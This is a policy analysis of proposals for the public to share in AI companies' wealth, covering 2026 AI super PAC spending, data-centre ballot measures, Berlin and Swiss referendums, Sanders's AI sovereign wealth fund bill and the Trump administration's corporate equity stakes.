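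Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to help Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. In a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York, the network spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but Leading the Future gained little because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

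Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. Republicans lost close races all over the country, so these defeats don't show that AI money hurt them. They are also little evidence of what most of the spending did. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated a few days before the election that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Much of the rest went to primaries or safe seats, where it could earn the gratitude of a likely winner but could rarely change which party won.

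Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost had records favourable to AI. It did not compare them with the Republicans who won, and 13 out of 15 would be unremarkable if most House Republicans had similar records. Newsweek classed the records of only two of the five defeated Republican senators as strongly favourable.

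Spending per contest also differed greatly. California's billionaires put $378 million into one campaign, whereas the AI networks' total averages less than $1.2 million per seat. Most voters in a congressional election already know which party they prefer, and the ballot shows each candidate's party. A new tax has no party label, so advertising can do more to shape what people think it is. Opponents of the California tax could also make it sound risky without defending billionaires, but when a super PAC supported a candidate, the other side could easily say that AI companies had bought her.

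The billionaires' campaign faced the same accusation and still won, so voters don't automatically reject the side with rich donors. It probably helped that teachers, doctors and firefighters spoke for that side. AI companies might therefore have much more success fighting a specific AI tax than they had electing candidates, especially if professionals and pensioners joined them.

### What the data centre votes show

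Voters rejected data centres in 40 of the 41 ballot measures about them in November. Votes on an issue rarely go the same way almost everywhere, so this is strong evidence that many Americans want fewer data centres nearby. In a Gallup survey in May, seven in ten respondents opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

Some of the anger at data centres was about who gained from them and who paid. Democratic-aligned groups spent $140 million on advertising against data centres. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, told Newsweek that developers were getting tax breaks while residents paid higher electricity bills. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted after accusing him of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. People who resent public money going to technology companies may be open to taxing those companies.

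But refusing a subsidy is much easier than raising a tax. Someone who votes against a data centre may simply want quieter streets, cheaper electricity or enough water. A community that turns one away also gives up some property tax, which can leave it with less to spend. These results fit the experiments in which fear of automation increased support for limits on the technology more than support for compensation.

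A better test would be to offer residents a yearly payment for accepting a data centre. If most still refused, that would suggest they cared more about stopping construction than sharing the profits. The votes in November show only that local opposition can win without the rest of the left's economic programme.

### Berlin voted for expropriation, and nothing changed hands

Berlin's voters went further than voters in any American ballot. In September 2021, about 59% asked the city government to draft a law taking over the apartments of companies that owned more than 3,000 in the city, roughly 240,000 apartments in total. More than four-fifths of Berlin's households rented, rents had risen quickly, and Germany's constitutional court had struck down the city's rent cap earlier that year. Many voters could therefore expect to gain personally, and the landlords could not move their buildings.

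Germany's constitution also gave campaigners a legal argument that Americans lack. Article 15 allows the state to take land, natural resources and means of production into public ownership through a law that sets the compensation. No government had ever used it, so nobody knew how far below the market price the compensation could be. The city estimated the cost at about €29 billion to €36 billion, or up to €150,000 per apartment. Campaigners proposed paying much less, with some estimates below €10 billion.

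The referendum did not bind the government. On the same day, voters made the Social Democrats the largest party in Berlin's parliament, although their leader, Franziska Giffey, opposed expropriation. Her coalition referred the question to a commission of experts. In June 2023 most of the commission concluded that the takeover would be legal and could cost less than the market price. But by then, after a repeat election, the conservative Christian Democrats led the city in coalition with the Social Democrats. The new coalition proposed only a general law setting conditions for any future takeover.

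By the end of 2025, more than four years after the 2021 vote, Berlin had not taken over any apartments under Article 15. Campaigners had published their own bill and hoped to put it to a binding referendum. Shortly before the vote, however, city-owned companies had agreed to buy about 14,750 apartments from two large landlords for roughly €2.5 billion, or around €167,000 each. The landlords were happy to sell at that price, so the purchase expanded public ownership without taking wealth from them.

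Even a majority vote, cast in secret after a long campaign, could not make Berlin's reluctant government act. The vote was not binding, and a binding one would have removed one obstacle. Americans who want a public fund to take half of AI companies' stock cannot hold a binding vote on it. The United States has no national referendum, and a state could not compel a company to give its shares to a federal fund.

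### Switzerland's inheritance tax

Swiss voters can change their constitution by referendum, so a national majority that also wins most of the cantons can overrule parliament. On 30 November 2025 they voted on a proposal from the Social Democrats' youth wing for a 50% federal tax on inheritances and gifts above 50 million francs, with the revenue going to climate policy. Only about 2,500 people were rich enough to be affected. About 78% of voters rejected the tax, and it lost in every canton.

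The proposal made no exception for family businesses. The heirs to a company worth 150 million francs would have owed 50 million, and many would have had to borrow or sell shares to pay. Some owners said publicly that they would leave the country. A study for the federal government estimated that departures and other avoidance could remove more than three-quarters of the wealth subject to the tax. As in California, people who would never owe the tax had reason to worry about losing the income tax that wealthy residents already paid.

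The size of the proposed tax explains only part of the defeat. In 2015 about 71% of Swiss voters had rejected a much lower inheritance tax, of 20% above 2 million francs, although it would have affected more families. Yet the Swiss are used to taxing wealth, since every canton charges a low yearly tax on it that starts well below the fortunes of the very rich. Voters who live with that tax evidently saw a very steep one on a few thousand people as a different kind of tax.

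Swiss voters have been more generous when the cost was less visible. In March 2024, 58% approved a trade union proposal to pay pensioners an extra month's pension each year, against the advice of the government and parliament. Almost everyone could expect to receive the money eventually, and nobody had yet settled which taxes would pay for it.

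## Bills, deals and company offers in Washington, 2025 and 2026

Since January 2025, the Trump administration has arranged to take shares in dozens of companies without asking Congress to vote on any of the deals. The best-known bill to take shares in AI companies went to a Senate committee in June 2026 with Bernie Sanders as its only sponsor.

### What the Sanders bill would do

The U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, applies to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. This includes revenue from running AI data centres, supplying chips and computers for them, making robots that use AI, and developing or selling any model whose training took at least 10²⁵ calculations, a scale that leading models reached in 2023.

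The threshold is low for companies that Sanders describes as the largest in AI. Anthropic's sales were running at almost $47 billion a year in May, more than 200 times the threshold, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). Axios expected the tax to reach Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX as well (*Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan*, 2026).

Each company would have to pay the tax in new shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. It would issue 100 more to the Treasury, which would then own half the company. The company would lose no cash, but each old share would represent half as large a stake. The rule covers every class of share, so founders could not keep control through special shares with extra votes. Sanders calls the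 tax one-time, but a company that later issued more shares, even to its own staff, would have to give the government an equal number.

Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI operations, while AT&T took two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in 1982. The new AI company could not belong to, lend to or share a director with a company in any other business. Read literally, this rule would force Microsoft to give up its stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google to give up theirs in Anthropic.

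A commission of seven would run the fund, with no more than four members from one party. The president would nominate them from lists provided by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. Members would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The Supreme Court has been weakening this kind of protection since 2020.

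The commission would vote the government's shares and choose as many directors as those votes allowed. With half the votes, it could block any decision and would fall just short of being able to impose one alone. Other shareholders rarely all vote together, so it would usually win. Its directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at shareholders' expense. Sanders seems to want this power at least as much as the money. He told reporters that board members could stop decisions that might cause widespread job loss, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*.

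BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and he would have to reintroduce it. Ron Wyden, the Democrat in line to chair that committee, has a milder plan. Fortune (2026) reported that he wants a new excise tax and less favourable tax treatment for AI data centres, with some of the money going to displaced workers.

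### Where $1,000 a year would come from

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year could give everyone in America more than $1,000. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million residents ($85 a month). But these payments would use up the whole payout, leaving nothing for the health care, education and housing that the bill also mentions.

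The source of the $350 billion is much less clear. The bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell shares. Sanders said the money would come from company dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies don't make a profit. The government's shares would carry the same rights as everyone else's, so to pay the fund $350 billion, companies would have to pay private shareholders $350 billion too. The total of $700 billion is more than the roughly $630 billion that all the companies in the S&P 500 paid in dividends in 2024.

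Fast-growing technology companies usually pay out well under 1% of their market value each year, and many pay nothing. At 0.5%, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $100 per person.

The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund a year, but dividend payments would not start until Congress passed another law to spend the money.

### What the shares would be worth afterwards

The $7 trillion estimate uses current share prices, so it assumes investors would still value the whole AI industry at $14 trillion after the law passed. They would have several reasons to value it at less.

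Under the rule on new shares, the government receives as many new shares as investors do, which can leave the earlier private owners worse off. Suppose a company is worth 100 after the tax, with 50 belonging to the fund and 50 to private owners. New investors put in 10, which the company spends on a data centre worth 10. The company is now worth 110, and the fund still owns half, or 55. The private half is also worth 55, but 10 of that belongs to the new investors, so the earlier private owners are left with 45, a loss of 5. They would break even only if the company turned the 10 into something worth 20.

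AI companies that needed money would therefore have a strong reason to borrow instead, and the debt would make them more likely to fail in a downturn. The same rule would make it expensive to pay staff in shares, as many AI companies do. A start-up with AI sales of $190 million would also have good reason to stay below $200 million.

The commission's goals are another reason. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) argues that directors allowed to vote against a company's financial interests would undermine the fund, which depends on the company's profits. This overstates the harm if directors rarely vote that way, but investors would not know in advance how often they would.

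If these worries cut the companies' total value by a third, the fund would be worth about $4.7 trillion, and 5% of it would pay about $680 per person. Sanders's office says the companies would bear any losses and the government would not. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but half of any fall in value would still come out of the fund, reducing payments to the public.

The fall might also be modest. The tax would leave companies their cash, data centres and customers, and they could still reinvest their profits without penalty. A government that owned half the industry might raise its value by protecting it from new competitors, which the American Action Forum lists among the plan's dangers.

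### Whether it is a tax or a taking

If courts treated the transfer as a taking of property, the government would owe the owners compensation. At $7 trillion, the compensation would be about as much as the federal government spends in a year.

The bill therefore calls the measure an excise, a tax on an activity. Congress may set an excise at any rate as long as it is the same throughout the country. In *Flint v. Stone Tracy Co.* (1911), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on corporations' income as an excise on doing business in corporate form. Sanders's lawyers could argue that his bill similarly taxes the business of AI and uses the company's shares only to measure what it owes. A high rate does not by itself make a tax unconstitutional, and the top estate tax rate was 77% for more than thirty years.

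Opponents would reply that a tax of half of a company's shares is a tax on property, because the company would owe it whatever its sales that year. That would probably make it a "direct" tax, which Congress must divide among the states by population. No tax on AI companies could work that way. West Virginia, for example, has about one in 190 Americans and hardly any AI companies, but its taxpayers would owe roughly $36 billion, about a third of what the state produces in a year.

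The Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes from this rule, but a company doesn't earn income by issuing shares. Supporters of wealth taxes had hoped that *Moore v. United States* (2024) would help their case. It concerned a tax on Americans for profits that foreign companies had earned but not paid out to them. The Supreme Court upheld the tax by seven votes to two, but on the narrow ground that the companies had received the income. The majority said it was not ruling on taxes on holdings, wealth or rises in value. Four of the nine justices wrote or joined opinions saying that Congress can't tax gains as income until someone has realised them. *Moore* therefore leaves the question open, but the court seems unfriendly to wealth taxes.

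The closest precedent on takings is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A Depression-era programme required raisin growers to hand part of their crop to the government, which in one year demanded 47%. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, even though the growers kept a right to some of the proceeds. A demand for half of a company's shares looks similar, especially when it comes with votes and board seats, which an ordinary tax does not. But judges have long refused to treat genuine taxes as takings, and the government would receive newly created shares, not ones that anyone already owned.

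Sanders's bill would probably lose in the current Supreme Court. A version that let companies pay in cash or non-voting shares would look more like a tax. It would also fit more easily into a reconciliation bill, where the present bill's provisions on boards and forced separation would face objections. But it would give up the control over AI companies that Sanders wants.

### Shares without a vote in Congress

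The administration's largest deal used money that Congress had already approved. Intel was due to receive grants under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which supports American chip factories. In August 2025 the government instead used the grant money to buy 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, for about $8.9 billion (Roytburg, *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, 2026). The government got 9.9% of the company but no seat on the board, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also gave up its right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or share in the profits from it.

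By July 2026 the Intel stake was worth $42 billion. The gain of about $33 billion equals almost $100 per American, but nobody received a payment, and Roytburg notes that no budget document records it. In May, when the stake was worth over $50 billion, Trump said that he "should have asked for more" (Malay Mail, 2026).

Other deals took much the same form, with the administration asking for a share of a company's business or earnings in return for something the company needed. The terms below come from Roytburg, from Rami and Griffin's (2026) *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns*, from CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* and from the Washington Examiner's *Unusual government interventions into the private sector under Trump*.

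| Company | What the government offered | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Grants for chip factories | 9.9% of the shares |
| Trilogy Metals | Investment, and approval for a road to its mining claims in Alaska | 10% of the shares |
| U.S. Steel | Permission for its sale to Nippon Steel of Japan | A "golden share", which gives special rights over some decisions |
| Westinghouse | Help with financing and permits for $80 billion of nuclear reactors | A fifth of profits above $17.5 billion |
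| Nvidia and AMD | Permission to sell certain chips to China | Part of the revenue from those sales |

In *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, a running tally from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Hillman counts 48 deals involving direct ownership since January 2025, with announced investments of $30.3 billion.

The legal basis for these stakes is weak. According to Roytburg, only one of the four agencies that hold them, the Development Finance Corporation, has clear authority to own shares, and Congress designed it for investments abroad. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued in March 2026. He called the deal an "extortionary" seizure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). The government answers that federal law authorised it. By late August the defendants had asked the court to dismiss the case. If Paisner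 wins, Rami and Griffin's sources expect trouble for other stakes that the Commerce Department bought with CHIPS Act money.

Some critics of the deals still support government stakes in companies. A former assistant secretary of defence argued in the Financial Times' *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* that such stakes can help secure vital supplies, but she wanted Congress to set rules for them. Congress was considering whether to use the renewal of the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on military supplies, to give presidents explicit authority to take them.

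A president can make the public an owner of Intel without a new law, but even with that authority he could not use the shares to support people who lose their jobs unless Congress approved the spending. The Constitution forbids the government to spend money that Congress has not appropriated, so dividends and sale proceeds normally go to the Treasury until Congress decides what to do with them.

### Trump's "partnership" and OpenAI's 5%

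On 5 June 2026, a few days after Sanders announced his plan, reporters asked Trump whether the government might take stakes in AI companies. He said he had spoken to all of the companies about ideas in which "pieces could be given to the American public", according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026). He said people would like AI better if they benefited from it, and promised a meeting with the companies soon. When a reporter noted that Sanders had proposed something similar, Trump said he had been talking about it for a year.

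President Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, without mentioning AI. No such fund exists, and an executive order can't create one, as the Cato Institute's Tad DeHaven points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*.

OpenAI's Sam Altman had been suggesting a public stake in AI companies to officials since before Sanders announced his proposal. In one version, the Miami Herald reported, several AI companies would donate shares to start a fund. The Financial Times reported in July that each leading company would give a 5% stake, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

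Nearly four months after his first remarks, Trump was still undecided about taking government stakes in AI companies. In a TIME interview published on 1 October, he said he would not nationalise the leading ones. When asked why he did not take shares in them as he had with Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

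The government would not have to pay compensation for a donated stake or find money to buy one. But a 5% stake would provide little per person. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave that much, the shares would be worth about $700 billion at his valuation, and paying out 5% of their value each year would provide about $100 per person. If only a few AI developers worth a total of $3 trillion took part, the annual payment would be about $22 per person.

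Comparing the offer with a profits tax gives a better sense of its value. The federal government takes 21% of corporate profits, so a company that earns $100 has $79 left, and a 5% stake is a claim on about $4 of that. Raising the tax on these companies from 21% to 25% would give the public roughly the same share of future profits, and the government would collect the money each year whether or not the companies paid dividends. The rate was 35% until 2018. By the same calculation, Sanders's proposed 50% stake is equivalent to a total tax rate of about 60%.

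### Reasons to want a stake, or to fear one

Sanders and Altman both say the public should share in AI's gains, but Sanders told reporters that Altman's approach did not go far enough because the public also needed the power to say no. Sharing the gains can conflict with having that power. If a commission stopped a company from selling software that replaced workers, it would usually reduce the profits that paid for everyone's dividend. Voters who relied on the dividend might then oppose the limits Sanders wants.

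DeHaven objects that a government with shares in AI companies can't treat them neutrally, since it also regulates, taxes and investigates them and buys their products. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion. A stake that size gives the government a financial reason to help the company grow. If officials had to decide whether a new model was too dangerous to release, delaying it could cost the Treasury billions. That may be partly why giving the government a small stake appeals to a company that wants light regulation.

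David Sacks, who had been Trump's adviser on AI, attacked the idea the same morning that Trump supported it. He warned that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of companies and government and could bring a "CCP-style [Chinese Communist Party] social credit system". That comparison is exaggerated for a 5% stake without votes, but harder to dismiss for a commission with half of the votes in every large AI company, because many people now get information and advice from those companies' chatbots. Sanders's bill limits how many commissioners can come from one party and makes the commission publish its votes every quarter, but a future majority could repeal those safeguards and keep the shares.

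Free-market critics also fear that public ownership would insure AI companies against failure. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* argues that lenders who expect a rescue stop watching a company's risks, so its managers take more of them. Sanders's bill bars the fund from rescuing failing AI companies, but it can't stop a later Congress from rescuing them with other money. Investors lent to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at low interest rates for years because they expected the government to rescue them if necessary, although no law promised this. The government did rescue both companies in 2008.

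The danger would be greatest if the government paid for its shares. OpenAI's documents projected a loss of $14 billion in 2026, and Elon Musk's xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on sales of $3.2 billion. Lichtenberg calls a public stake in such companies "a bailout in a blazer". That description is unfair to a plan that takes the shares for free, but it would be reasonable for one that bought new shares at the market price.

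Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, objected on principle, writing that "asset seizure is evil", according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, blamed his own industry. He said he had spent six months warning other executives that they were going to be nationalised, and that companies which boasted of replacing most of their staff with AI might as well "sign up for Bernie Sanders' manifesto".

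### What the companies and possible candidates propose

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The fund would give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in AI's growth.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts more emphasis on taxes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he suggests taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for long-term income support if job losses are large and permanent. He also mentions investment accounts for everyone. Musk has called for federal cheques large enough to provide a "universal high income".

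Sanders's bill cites all three as supporters of sharing AI's wealth, but none of these statements endorses giving up half of a company. Amodei's proposal also depends on job losses that have not happened. Politicians who want to tax the companies can still use these statements, because the companies can't easily call sharing their gains a fringe idea.

Politicians whom commentators often name as possible presidential candidates for 2028 differ as much within each party as between the parties. Among Democrats, Gavin Newsom fought California's billionaire tax and Ro Khanna supported it. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona took a middle course in September 2025, proposing that AI companies pay into a fund for training workers and building infrastructure. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who ran in 2020, wants to tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centres use. A Democratic nominee could therefore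 promise to make AI companies pay without proposing public ownership.

On the Republican side, Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that AI would make workers more productive and would not replace them. Josh Hawley, one of the four Republican senators whom Crawford named as possible partners for Democrats, has been far more alarmed. He and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced a bill in 2025 to make large employers report layoffs caused by AI. Another of his bills, with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have officials test advanced AI and draw up options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation. That bill is meant to improve safety and would give displaced workers nothing, but it shows that a Republican senator can propose considering nationalisation.

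### How far AI divides the parties in Congress

Congress has split along party lines much less over regulating AI than over taxing the rich. In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision, after conservative senators and Republican governors joined Democrats in opposing it. The rest of the bill, which cut taxes and health spending, became law with no Democratic votes.

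Newsweek's scorecard of members' records on AI also suggests that Republicans differ on the issue, since it did not rate most of their defeated senators as strongly favourable to AI, although defeated members are a poor sample of their party.

There is no majority in Congress for redistribution. Republicans who dislike AI companies have mostly proposed rules, disclosure and protection for children, and the administration has resisted several of these. Even the bills on jobs are modest. One from House Democrats would have a congressional agency study which jobs AI is creating and destroying. Sanders told reporters in June that he was talking to other senators about his bill. By August none had signed on, even though Democrats and allied independents held 47 seats.

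### What has moved so far

| Measure | Route | Size | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of AI companies' shares | Act of Congress | $7 trillion, by Sanders's estimate | In a Senate committee |
| New taxes on AI companies or data centres | Act of Congress | Varies by proposal | Proposals by individual Democrats |
| 5% of leading AI companies | Donation | Perhaps $150 billion to $700 billion | A reported offer |
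| Stakes in chipmakers, mines and other companies | Deals by federal agencies | $30.3 billion in announced investments | Many in force; one in court |
| Investment accounts for children | Reconciliation law of 2025 | $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028 | In force |

The $30.3 billion the federal government has put into company stakes is less than half of one per cent of Sanders's fund, and most of it went into companies that make things the government considers vital to national defence. Fear of job loss had little to do with those deals. It has had more influence on discussion of federal stakes in AI companies, since Trump presented his idea as a way to make the public like AI.

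Only the children's accounts, known as Trump accounts, have given individual citizens something to own. Republicans created them in the same 2025 budget law. The Treasury deposits $1,000 for each newborn citizen into funds that track American shares, including those of the large technology companies. With about 3.6 million births a year, this costs about $3.6 billion annually.

Private donors can also add money. In December 2025 Michael and Susan Dell promised $6.25 billion, enough to put $250 into the accounts of 25 million children. An AI company could share its wealth the same way now, in cash and without a new law, but adults who lost their jobs would get nothing because the accounts are for children.
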